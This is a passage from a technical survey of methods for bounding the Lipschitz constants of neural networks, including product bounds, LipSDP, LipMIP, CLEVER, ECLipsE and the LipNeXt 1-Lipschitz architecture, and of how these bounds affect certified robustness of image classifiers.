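Such a constant gives a tiny certified radius. Suppose that AlexNet's highest score for a photograph is 10 above the next. The certified radius is the margin divided by √2 L, which is

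10 / (1.414 × 36.2 million) ≈ 0.0000002.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest change to an 8-bit photograph is 1/255, or about 0.004, in one colour value of one pixel. This is 20,000 times the certified radius, so the certificate covers no other photograph. Covering that change would require a margin of about 200,000. Even with SeqLip's estimate, the radius would be only 0.0000013. Both radii are in the range where Murray found that rounding caused false certificates for other image classifiers.

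In 2018, Scaman and Virmaux could not say whether AlexNet's true constant was close to these bounds or far below them.

### ResNet-50: a gap of 40 orders of magnitude

Five years later, in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) compared upper and lower bounds for larger networks, including ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier that they trained on ImageNet. Their upper bound is the product of the Lipschitz constants of the layers and residual blocks. Their lower bound is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian over 200,000 training images.

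The gap between the two bounds reached about 40 orders of magnitude. The upper bound was already around 10²⁷ before training began. A factor of 3.5 for each of 50 layers is enough to produce that value, so it need not reflect extreme weights.

Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound is much closer to the truth, and they offer several pieces of evidence:

- They trained a small network with two inputs on 45 points in three classes. The lower bound was 136 and the upper bound was 389. The steepest slope on a grid of a million points was 144. It occurred near a boundary between classes, where some of the training points also lay.
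- For ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the steepest slope at any ImageNet training image was about 280. They took the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes and averaged them in pairs to make new inputs. The slopes at these inputs were larger overall, but by less than a factor of 2.
- For six networks trained on CIFAR-10, they moved the training images slightly with an adversarial attack. The steepest measured slope changed by at most 6%, and in half of the networks it went down.

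This evidence concerns the "effective Lipschitz constant", which covers only the data and nearby inputs. Most arrays of pixel values look nothing like photographs, and the slopes could be steeper for those inputs. Still, a factor of 2 is negligible next to 40 orders of magnitude, so the product bound for ResNet-50 is almost entirely slack near real images.

Some of the product bound's growth with depth, however, reflects a real increase in the network's steepest slope. Khromov and Singh trained small networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 units. From two hidden layers on, the steepest slope at the training data rose roughly with the square of the depth, while the product bound rose roughly with the cube. Before training, the steepest measured slope had fallen with depth, so the increase came from training.

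### What measured slopes can and cannot prove

The largest slope found in the data cannot safely replace the huge upper bound, because a value below the true constant gives a certified radius that is too large. In the 10-layer network with two inputs, the steepest slope at the 15,000 data points was 10.0, while the grid search found a slope of 17.1. A radius based on the data points would be too large by a factor of 1.7. Simulated annealing, a random search designed to find high values, reached only 5.8.

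The lower bound improves slowly as more images are sampled. In Khromov and Singh's measurements of ResNet-18, the steepest slope among 50,000 random ImageNet images was on average 21% below the steepest among all 1.2 million, and with 400,000 images it was still 6% below. Measuring slopes also takes a lot of computation, because each Jacobian has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Computing one for every ImageNet training image takes almost as long as training the network, so the lower bound requires much more computation than the valid upper bound.

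A lower bound also limits what any better method could achieve. ResNet-18 has a slope of about 280 at some training image, so its Lipschitz constant is at least that. Even a verifier using the exact constant could certify a radius of at most 0.025 for a margin of 10, while certificates are usually tested at radii of 0.141 or more. Computing the constant exactly would therefore improve enormously on the product bound but still give certificates too weak for ordinary use. A local constant, however, could be smaller.

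### Networks with random weights

Mathematicians can prove more about networks whose weights are random, as they are before training. In *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* (2023), Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues study ReLU networks with d inputs, one output and N units in each hidden layer. They draw the hidden weights from a normal distribution with variance 2/N, so that each hidden layer preserves the squared length of its input on average.

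With one hidden layer, the true constant is very likely to lie between two fixed multiples of √d, whatever the width. For deeper networks with L hidden layers, Geuchen and colleagues prove that it is very likely to be at least √d/4 if the width is at least a fixed multiple of dL². Their upper bound grows exponentially with depth, so these bounds do not determine how fast the true constant grows with depth. But Geuchen and colleagues cite an earlier result for extremely wide networks without biases, in which the constant is at most about √d, up to logarithmic factors, at any depth.

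On the same networks, the product bound grows exponentially with depth. An N × N matrix with these random weights has a spectral norm of about 2√2, or 2.8, when N is large. Ten such matrices contribute a factor of about 33,000, although on average each layer leaves the length of a vector unchanged. The output layer contributes another factor of about √N. With 100 inputs and a million units per layer, √d is 10, while the output layer's factor alone is 1,000. In extremely wide networks without biases, this exponential growth is therefore entirely due to the method of calculation.

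### Batch normalization can make the true constant grow

Batch normalization, a common way to make deep networks easier to train, rescales each feature (the output of one unit) according to its values across a batch of examples. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that it can make a network's true Lipschitz constant grow exponentially with depth, even when every weight matrix has spectral norm 1. They treat the whole batch as the network's input, and in their basic version each layer divides every feature by its Euclidean length across the batch.

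A small example shows how this can happen. Take a batch of two examples with two features, and draw each feature as an arrow whose coordinates are its values on the two examples. Every layer does two things to the arrows a and b:

1. It replaces them with 0.87a + 0.5b and −0.5a + 0.87b. The weight matrix is a rotation by 30 degrees, so its spectral norm is 1.
2. It rescales both new arrows to length 1.

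If a and b have length 1 and point in the same direction, the new arrows have lengths 1.37 and 0.37 before rescaling. They still point in that direction after any number of layers. If a and b differ by a small angle, each layer exactly doubles the tangent of that angle, because rescaling enlarges the shorter arrow by a factor of about 2.7, along with any difference in it.

Suppose one batch has parallel arrows and another has arrows at an angle whose tangent is 0.001. The batches are about 0.001 apart. After ten layers, the angle in the second batch is 46 degrees and the batches are more than 0.5 apart, so the Lipschitz constant is at least 500. With one more layer, half the initial difference produces the same final angle, so the lower bound on the constant doubles with every layer.

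The product of the weights' spectral norms is 1 at any depth, but it is not a valid bound for this network because it leaves out the normalization steps. A single normalization step can be arbitrarily steep where a feature is close to zero on the whole batch, so software usually adds a small constant before dividing. No arrow in the example is shorter than 0.36 before rescaling, so the example does not rely on such features.

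Soleymani and colleagues prove the general result for two or more features. They start from two nearly identical batches. In one, some feature is an exact combination of the others and remains so in every layer, while in the other the layers gradually pull the features apart. The proof extends to networks with ReLU and to the usual form of batch normalization, which subtracts the mean first. They also construct classifiers whose margin on a certain input stays above a fixed value at every depth, while the change needed to flip the answer shrinks exponentially.

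Random testing would probably miss this. In their experiments with two features, the constructed pairs of batches moved apart exponentially with depth, but for randomly chosen pairs of nearby batches, the ratio of output change to input change stayed almost flat, even at the 95th percentile.

They also looked for signs of the effect in ordinary image classifiers. They treated each image as a matrix of pixels and compared several kinds of noise of equal strength. A ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10 was much more robust to noise that changed only the singular values of this matrix than to independent noise in every pixel. This fits their explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the theorem is about a matrix of examples and features, while the experiment changes the pixel matrix of a single image. Noise that shifted whole rows or columns of pixels was also harmful, although it often left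 measures of the image's rank unchanged or lowered them.

### Fixed statistics at inference

At inference, batch normalization normally uses fixed statistics saved during training, so it multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds another, regardless of the other examples in the batch. Khromov and Singh treat it this way in their upper bound for ResNet-50. The theorem by Soleymani and colleagues does not cover this case, because its proof requires the scaling to change with the input.

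But fixed statistics do not guarantee a small constant. Suppose the network in the example saves the scaling from the batch with parallel arrows. Every layer then multiplies one feature by 0.73 and the other by 2.73 after the rotation. Ten layers together act as a single matrix with a spectral norm of about 2,000, which is the network's exact Lipschitz constant for a single example. The product bound, with the scaling included, is 2.73¹⁰, or about 23,000.

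This network's true constant is large, at 2,000, and the bound is 11 times larger. A tighter analysis, such as the exact and semidefinite methods that work on small networks, could remove the factor of 11. Reducing the true constant would require different weights or scaling, which is why some researchers build networks whose constant is 1 from the start.

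## Small networks under exact and semidefinite methods: tighter global and local Lipschitz constants

The product bound uses one number per layer and doesn't account for how the layers interact. Other methods use more information and give tighter bounds, but they take more computation, and most have been applied only to networks far smaller than ResNet-50.

### LipSDP: turning slopes into a matrix inequality

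*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, which uses the fact that the slope of ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. When two inputs to a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, differ by Δx, the inputs to the hidden units differ by Δv = W₁Δx. If the hidden units' outputs differ by Δz, the network's outputs differ by W₂Δz.

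For each unit i, Δzᵢ = sᵢΔvᵢ for some average slope sᵢ between 0 and 1. It follows that

Δzᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ) = sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)Δvᵢ² ≥ 0.

LipSDP looks for a number ρ and non-negative weights λᵢ, called multipliers, such that

ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖W₂Δz‖² ≥ 2 Σ λᵢ Δzᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ)

for all vectors Δx and Δz, even those the network can't produce. For the changes it can produce, the right-hand side is at least zero. Therefore ‖W₂Δz‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², and √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

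Let Λ be the diagonal matrix of multipliers. The condition holds exactly when the matrix with rows (ρI, −W₁ᵀΛ) and (−ΛW₁, 2Λ − W₂ᵀW₂) is positive semidefinite, meaning its quadratic form is never negative. Finding the smallest such ρ is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex optimization problem that solvers can handle in polynomial time.

The network ReLU(3x₁) + ReLU(x₂) has a product bound of 4.24 and a true constant of √10, or 3.16. LipSDP finds the true constant, with ρ = 10 and multipliers 10/9 and 10. To check this by hand, let a and b be the changes in x₁ and x₂, and p and q the changes in the two units' outputs. Multiplying out confirms that

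10(a² + b²) − (p + q)² = (20/9)p(3a − p) + 20q(b − q) + 10(a − p/3)² + 10(b − q)² + (p/3 − 3q)².

The slope condition makes the first two terms on the right non-negative, and the rest are squares, so the output change p + q is at most √10 times the length of the input change. A verifier can check such an identity without relying on the solver that found the multipliers.

Setting every multiplier to ‖W₂‖² recovers the product bound. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, give the corresponding choice for any depth, so the best LipSDP bound is never worse than the product bound. They say the product bound is loose because it holds for any activation with Lipschitz constant 1. For example, it also holds for |x|, whose slope can be −1.

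LipSDP is not exact in general. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (Yin and Lesage-Landry, 2026) points out that the matrix inequality is sufficient for a bound but not necessary. For the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which always outputs 0, LipSDP gives 1, while the true constant is 0 and the product bound is 2. The multipliers treat the two slopes as independent, so the method allows one unit to be on while the other is off, even though both have the same input.

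### Why a local constant can be much smaller

All of these bounds cover the whole input space, but a certificate for one image needs only a small region around it. Many units there are either on for every input or off for every input. Consider the network

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(8x₁ + 20) − ReLU(8x₁ + 12) + ReLU(6x₂ − 24) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

If we measure input changes in the maximum norm, the Lipschitz constant of a network with one output is the largest value, over all points, of the sum of the absolute slopes with respect to each input. This network is steepest where the second unit is off and the others are on, for example at (−2, 5). The slopes there are 9 and 7, so the global constant is 16.

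Now restrict both inputs to between −1 and 1. The first two units are always on, and their slopes cancel. The third is always off. Only the fourth can switch, and the network simplifies to

f(x₁, x₂) = 8 + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Its local constant is 2, an eighth of the global one. A unit that is always off in a region contributes nothing, and one that is always on contributes a fixed amount, so the maximization only has to cover the units that can switch. Here that leaves 2 on/off patterns instead of 16. The product of infinity norms is 32 on any region because it depends only on the weights.

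In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) compute local constants with an SDP that describes ReLU more closely than LipSDP does. The dual SDP can show that a computed bound is exact. These SDPs are intractable for practical networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so Ebihara and colleagues replace the network with a smaller one that gives identical outputs near the chosen input, as the one-unit formula above does.

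### Propagating bounds on the Jacobian

Finding the exact steepest pattern can be slow, but a verifier can quickly compute a range for each entry of the Jacobian. Luo and colleagues describe Fast-Lip, which first bounds the input to every unit over the region and sorts the units into always on, always off and undecided. It then adds up the contributions to each slope, counting an undecided unit only where it makes the bound larger.

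Suppose both inputs of the four-unit network lie between −2 and 2. The first unit is always on and adds 8 to the slope in x₁. The second can be on or off, so it adds −8 or 0. The third is always off, and the fourth can be on or off, adding 1 or 0. The slope in x₁ therefore lies between 0 and 9 and the slope in x₂ between 0 and 1, so the local constant is at most 10.

*RecurJac* (2018) extends this calculation to deeper networks, working backwards from the output. It computes a range for each slope from one layer to the output, then combines these ranges with the weights and slope ranges of the layer before. Fast-Lip is the special case with two layers and ReLU.

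In *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, Shi and colleagues (2022) carry linear formulas through the calculation instead of plain ranges, similar to how symbolic intervals improve bounds on a network's outputs. They also treat the backward calculation of the slopes as part of the network, so that existing fast verifiers for graphics processors can bound it. Their method gave the tightest local constants in the maximum norm among the approximate methods they compared, and was much faster than exact computation.

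The bound of 10 in the example is still larger than the true local constant, which is 8. A slope of 9 in x₁ requires the second unit to be off and the fourth to be on. This happens only when x₁ is below −1.5 and x₁ + x₂ is above 1, so x₂ would have to be above 2.5, which is outside the region.

### LipMIP: an exact local constant

Jordan and Dimakis find the exact value with a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their method, LipMIP, handles the maximum norm and the norm that sums the changes. It works as follows:

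1. Compute a range from l to u for the input v of every unit over the region.
2. Give each undecided unit a variable a that must be 0 or 1, with the constraint l(1 − a) ≤ v ≤ ua. If a = 1, this forces v to be at least 0. If a = 0, it forces v to be at most 0.
3. Write the network's outputs and its slopes as linear constraints on these variables. The slopes involve products of a with other bounded quantities, which linear inequalities can also express.
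4. Ask a solver for the largest size of the slope vector.

In the example, setting the second unit's variable to 0 and the fourth's to 1 contradicts the limits on x₂, so the solver rejects that combination and returns 8.

A solver usually starts by letting the variables take fractional values, which gives an upper bound. It then fixes the variables one at a time and drops groups of patterns that cannot produce a slope steeper than the steepest found so far. If it runs out of time, its current upper bound is still valid. The running time is exponential in the worst case but often much shorter in practice. Jordan and Dimakis also show that, under a standard assumption about the hardness of logic problems, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the local constant with a useful guarantee. Shi and colleagues report that mixed-integer programming is often too slow for networks only slightly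 larger than the ones it can handle.

LipMIP resembles a program analysis that keeps a separate slope bound for each path, where a path is a pattern of active units. With inputs between −2 and 2, the two undecided units allow four patterns. Three of these occur, and their slopes add up to 0, 2 and 8. Jacobian propagation merges the patterns entry by entry and obtains 10. The Lipschitz matrices of Chaudhuri and colleagues are merged in the same way at a branch.

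For both programs and networks, merging paths takes roughly one pass through the code or layers, while analyzing them separately is more precise but can take exponential time. Restricting the inputs helps by ruling out paths. Bounding each path separately is enough to give the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network, but for a program, a verifier must also prove continuity.

### CLEVER: an estimate without a certificate

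*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) uses a statistical score, CLEVER, to estimate how far an input must move before a classifier's answer changes. Let g be the score of the class predicted at the original input minus the score of one rival class. CLEVER samples many points in a ball around the input and computes the size of g's gradient at each. It then takes the largest value in each batch of samples and fits a distribution to these maxima.

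Extreme value theory justifies the fit. If suitably scaled maxima of many random samples converge to a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. CLEVER uses the reverse Weibull family, which has a finite upper endpoint. It takes the estimated endpoint as the local Lipschitz constant and divides g at the original input by it to get a radius. The score is the smallest such radius over all rival classes.

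This estimate can be too optimistic. If the inputs of the four-unit network range between −1.51 and 1.51, the local constant is again 8, but the network reaches that slope only where x₁ is below −1.5, which is about 0.3% of the region. 100 random points have a 72% chance of all missing this strip. The slopes at each sampled point would then add up to either 0 or 2, with no sign of a steeper part. A radius based on 2 would be four times as large as the bound of 8 supports.

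Sampling scales well because it needs only the network's gradients. In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) ran it on a 121-layer DenseNet trained on ImageNet, a network much larger than those in the SDP experiments below. They also adapted it to networks whose inputs first pass through a non-differentiable step, a common defence that hides useful gradients from an attacker.

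### Making the semidefinite method faster

The LipSDP matrix for a deep network has rows for every hidden unit. In the experiments in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025), LipSDP took 3.8 seconds on a network with 5 layers of 60 units and 417 seconds on one with 25 layers.

Most of this matrix is zero, because each layer interacts only with its neighbours. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, use this sparsity to replace the large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones, with no loss of accuracy. Fazlyab and colleagues instead split the network into pieces, compute a bound for each and multiply the results. This is faster, and the bounds can be computed in parallel, but it loses information at every split, just as the product bound does at every layer.

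A 2024 method called ECLipsE-Fast goes through the layers in order and needs no SDP solver. For input changes of length at most 1, it keeps a matrix M such that the change Δz after each layer satisfies ΔzᵀMΔz ≤ 1. The possible changes therefore lie in an ellipsoid. M starts as the identity matrix, which describes a ball of radius 1. For a layer with weights W and multipliers Λ, the new matrix is

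M_new = 2Λ − ΛWM⁻¹WᵀΛ.

Any diagonal Λ that keeps M_new positive definite gives a valid bound. ECLipsE-Fast uses one multiplier for the whole layer, equal to 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of WM⁻¹Wᵀ. After the last hidden layer, the bound is the length of the longest vector that the output weights can produce from a point in the ellipsoid.

For the network ReLU(3x₁) + ReLU(x₂), the product bound allows the first layer's output to change by any vector within a circle of radius 3 when the input changes by at most 1. ECLipsE-Fast narrows the circle to an ellipse with half-axes 3 and 2.18, which lowers the final bound from 4.24 to 3.71. Using a separate multiplier for each unit narrows the ellipse to half-axes 3 and 1 and gives the exact Lipschitz constant, 3.16.

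Syed and Hu derive four other formulas for the multipliers. One of them, ECLipsE-GC, uses a sum of absolute values to set a separate multiplier for each unit, and it gives the exact constant in this example. Computing sums is also faster than computing eigenvalues. No formula is best for every network, so Syed and Hu recommend computing several bounds and keeping the smallest.

The improvement over ECLipsE-Fast is modest. On four networks trained on MNIST, with three layers of 100 to 400 units, the best formula lowered the bound by 3% to 8%, for example from 19.92 to 18.92 for the widest network. For a random network with 100 layers of 100 units, the bound fell from 74.57 to 67.64. The largest network tested had 100 layers of 160 units.

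### Following a region through the layers

The local method of Xu and Sivaranjani, who had also developed ECLipsE-Fast, adds information about the input region. At each layer, it does the following:

1. It uses M to bound how fast each unit's input can change.
2. It runs the network at the centre of the region and adds the largest possible change in either direction. This gives a range for the unit's input.
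3. It narrows the range of slopes that the activation can have there. A ReLU whose input is always positive has slope exactly 1.
4. It chooses the multipliers using these slopes, computes the new M and moves on to the next layer.

If every slope in a layer is fixed, the method merges the layer's weights with those of the next. Of its three versions, the most accurate solves a small SDP for each layer with one multiplier per unit, the middle one uses a single multiplier per layer, and the fastest uses a formula. In all three, the number of steps grows linearly with depth.

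The next table shows results for a random network with 70 layers of 60 units, five inputs and two outputs. Its activation function is ELU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and levels off for negative ones. The local bounds cover a ball of radius 1. "Whole-network SDP" is a faster solver for the LipSDP problem.

| Method | Region | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | all inputs | 7.4 × 10¹³ | – |
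| ECLipsE-Fast | all inputs | 2.8 million | 0.13 s |
| LipSDP in 10-layer pieces | all inputs | 1,760 | 173 s |
| Whole-network SDP | all inputs | 201 | 563 s |
| Local method, formula | ball | 2.2 million | 1.0 s |
| Local method, most accurate | ball | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 131 s |

The whole-network solver took more than an hour when each layer had 80 units. On the largest network in this comparison, which had 70 layers of 120 units, the most accurate local method took 24 minutes and gave a bound of 4,764, while the product bound was 8 × 10¹⁴.

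A computed local bound can be larger than a global one. For a network with 60 layers of 60 units, the most accurate local method gave a bound of 55, while the whole-network SDP gave a global bound of 3.4. The local method fixes each layer's multipliers before it reaches most of the later layers, so those multipliers can make the final bound looser.

Xu and Sivaranjani also varied the size of the ball for three random networks with 128 units per layer. These networks use leaky ReLU, which has slope 1 for positive inputs and 0.01 for negative ones. The table gives the bounds from the most accurate version.

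| Radius of the ball | 5 layers | 30 layers | 60 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 1.8 million | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1/5 | 1.61 | 85,000 | 9.3 × 10¹¹ |
| 1/25 | 0.946 | 0.0090 | 0.000029 |
| 1/3,125 | 0.235 | 0.0015 | 0.0000063 |
| Measured slope at the centre | 0.235 | 0.0015 | 0.0000063 |
| Product bound | 67 | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ | 4.3 × 10²¹ |

For the two deeper networks, the bound drops sharply as the radius shrinks from 1/5 to 1/25. A likely reason is that fixing the units in one layer narrows the ranges in the next, which fixes more units there, and so on through the network. In the smallest ball, the bound matches the measured slope at the centre, so no valid bound could be lower.

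The size of these gains depends partly on the networks' random weights. With such weights, most changes to the input shrink from layer to layer, while the product bound keeps growing.

### A trained network

Xu and Sivaranjani trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 units on MNIST, using a penalty on steep slopes. Its product bound was 236. The local bounds made the average certified radius 6.14 times larger, which is a useful gain but much smaller than those for the random networks.

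A local constant also holds only inside the ball for which the verifier computed it, so the certified radius is the smaller of the ball's radius and the margin divided by the product of √2 and the local constant. The middle version of the local method gave these bounds for one image and a version of the network trained without the penalty. The last column assumes a margin of 2.

| Radius of the ball | Local bound | Certified radius |
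|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 78.7 | 0.018 |
| 1/32 | 58.1 | 0.024 |
| 1/64 | 44.6 | 0.016 |
| 1/256 | 16.3 | 0.004 |

A ball of radius 1/32 works best, raising the certified radius from 0.018 to 0.024. In smaller balls the local bound keeps falling, but the certificate can't extend beyond the ball. With a margin of 10, the ball of radius 1/2 would certify a radius of 0.09, and none of the smaller balls in the table would do better.

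The ECLipsE experiments and those of Syed and Hu used fully connected networks. Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutional and residual networks to future work. The size of these networks would be an obstacle. For a layer with 150,528 units, the number of input values ResNet-50 takes, the matrix M would have about 23 billion entries if stored in full.

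## LipNeXt: building classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of one

A designer can fix a network's Lipschitz constant before training instead of estimating it afterwards. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the product bound is 1 at any depth, and the certified radius is the margin divided by √2. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on a CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but a change of size 0.07 to the photograph reduces that margin to zero. A classifier with constant 1 has a margin of only 0.34, which gives it a certified radius of 0.24.

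A Lipschitz bound of 1 can still be loose, because the network's true slope may be far below 1. Its scores then barely differ between an image of a cat and one of a dog, so the margins and certified radii are tiny. The layers therefore need to be able to reach a slope of 1 when composed.

### Layers that preserve length

Spectral normalization (2018) divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. This sets the largest singular value to 1, but the others can be smaller. For example, the diagonal matrices with entries (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) both have spectral norm 1, but applying one after the other halves every vector. Ten layers that alternate between these matrices shrink every vector by a factor of 32, while the product bound stays at 1.

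An orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors, has all singular values equal to 1, so it preserves the length of every vector. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the product bound for the weights is exact. Because these matrices scale all directions equally, they avoid the mismatch between layers that makes the bound too high in ordinary networks.

ReLU can shorten the gradient, because a unit that is off has slope 0 and removes its part. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves a theorem about networks with one output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and an activation that acts on each unit separately, never decreases and has Lipschitz constant 1. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear.

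It therefore can't compute |x|. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|, but both of its weight matrices have spectral norm √2. Dividing each matrix by √2 lowers the product bound to 1, but the network then computes |x|/2, whose true Lipschitz constant is 1/2.

Anil and colleagues replace ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts the units within small groups. With groups of two, GroupSort is the conditional swap from sorting programs. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so the gradient keeps its length. In the example, the first layer produces x/√2 and −x/√2. GroupSort puts |x|/√2 first and −|x|/√2 second, and output weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2 combine these into exactly |x|.

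Tanielian and Biau (2020), in *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks*, saw the same effect in small experiments. ReLU networks with orthogonal weights fitted the target functions worse than GroupSort networks, because the ReLU networks' true Lipschitz constants were much smaller than 1.

The problem arises when layers are applied only in sequence. A residual block can compute |x| with ReLU, as x + 2 ReLU(−x). The general rule for sums gives this block a bound of 3, so showing that its Lipschitz constant is 1 requires a separate proof that its slope is always 1 or −1. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) shows that residual ReLU networks of a suitable form can approximate any single-output function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a bounded region.

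### Orthogonal convolutions

Parseval networks, from 2017, added a training penalty that keeps the weight matrices approximately orthogonal. Anil and colleagues instead used an iterative procedure to find the nearest orthogonal matrix. Both methods suit dense layers, but image classifiers mostly use convolutions, which apply one small grid of weights (the kernel) at every position in the image.

Several later methods use the Fourier transform, which turns a convolution into a separate matrix for each spatial frequency. If all of these matrices preserve length, so does the convolution. BRONet, which Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, builds them from reflections of the form

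I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This reverses the part of a vector that lies in the span of V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged. The vector's length stays the same for any V, so training can change V freely. However, every such layer has to transform the image into frequencies and back, using complex numbers.

### How LipNeXt works

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids both convolutions and the conversion of free parameters into orthogonal matrices. Its largest model has about two billion parameters.

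An ordinary training step subtracts a multiple of the gradient from a weight matrix W, which usually leaves W no longer orthogonal. LipNeXt keeps it on the orthogonal manifold, the curved set of all orthogonal matrices:

1. It removes the part of the gradient that points away from the manifold.
2. It turns the rest into a small matrix A whose transpose is −A.
3. It replaces W with W exp(A), where exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … . For such an A, this is always a rotation, so the new W is orthogonal too.

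Computing the whole series would be slow, but A is small because the learning rate is small. LipNeXt stops after the A² term if the square root of the sum of A's squared entries is below 0.05, and keeps more terms for larger updates. Dropping the remaining terms introduces a slight error. For a rotation by 0.03 radians in two dimensions, the shortened series stretches vectors by about one part in ten million, which would add up to 0.1% after 10,000 steps. LipNeXt therefore resets all singular values to 1 at the end of each pass through the training data.

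Brau and colleagues warn that LipNeXt trains in reduced precision, so whether its Lipschitz constant is really 1 depends on the arithmetic of the whole training process. A user who needs a firm guarantee should compute upper bounds on the norms of the trained matrices.

The network must also combine information from neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues argue that a convolution on a single channel, with wrap-around at the edges, preserves length only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign. Their theorem fails for very small images. On a ring of three pixels, for example, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves length.

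It does hold if the image is at least 2k − 1 pixels wide and high for a k × k kernel, as it is in practice. In one dimension, a convolution turns two images with one bright pixel each into two shifted copies of the kernel. These copies must be perpendicular for the convolution to preserve all lengths. If the kernel has more than one nonzero entry, we can choose the shift so that only the first nonzero entry of one copy and the last of the other overlap. The product of these two entries would then have to be zero, which is impossible.

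LipNeXt therefore uses shifts directly. At each location in the image it stores a list of numbers, the features, and each block of the network does the following:

1. It adds a learned number that depends on the location.
2. It multiplies the features at every location by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. It moves one sixteenth of the features one place up, and equal shares down, left and right, with wrap-around at the edges. The other three quarters stay in place.
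4. It multiplies by Rᵀ and then by a second orthogonal matrix M, and adds a bias.
5. It applies an activation called β-Abs, which takes the absolute value of a share β of the features and leaves the rest unchanged. The default β is 0.75.

Each block extends the network's receptive field by one pixel in each direction, as a 3 × 3 convolution would. Removing the shifts lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%, and shifting every feature lowers it to 79.0%.

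β-Abs has slope 1 or −1 in every coordinate, so it preserves the length of the gradient. It can also sort a pair, because max(a, b) = (a + b + |a − b|)/2 and min(a, b) = (a + b − |a − b|)/2. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees, taking one absolute value and rotating back has this effect. Geometrically, an absolute value folds space along a flat surface, like a sheet of paper. A LipNeXt block is therefore a rigid motion followed by folds.

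After the last block, the network pools each feature by taking the Euclidean length of its values at all locations. This step has a Lipschitz constant of 1 by the triangle inequality. A plain average over 64 locations would have a constant of 1/8 and would shrink the margins unless it were rescaled.

### Accuracy by radius and size

Researchers usually report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at Euclidean radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (0.141, 0.282 and 0.424). A change of 36/255 could shift one colour value of one pixel by 36 brightness levels, or all 3,072 values by about two thirds of a level each. The table gives results that Hu and colleagues report. Cayley (2021) and AOL (2022) are earlier designs, and "extra" means additional training images from an image generator.

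| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, extra | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
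| LipNeXt, extra | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At a similar size, LipNeXt improves on BRONet mostly at the larger radii. Without extra training images, making LipNeXt four times larger lowers its certified accuracy at those radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting on a small dataset. The extra images raise certified accuracy more than the change of architecture does.

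The largest model is about as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-18. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 to 93.0% accuracy without generated images, but its accuracy fell to 0.28% when AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, could change each image by up to 0.5.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate models for radii of 36/255 and 1. LiResNet, a 2023 design, penalizes a large Lipschitz constant during training.

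| Model | Parameters | Accuracy (36/255 model) | Certified, 36/255 | Accuracy (radius-1 model) | Certified, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet, extra | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

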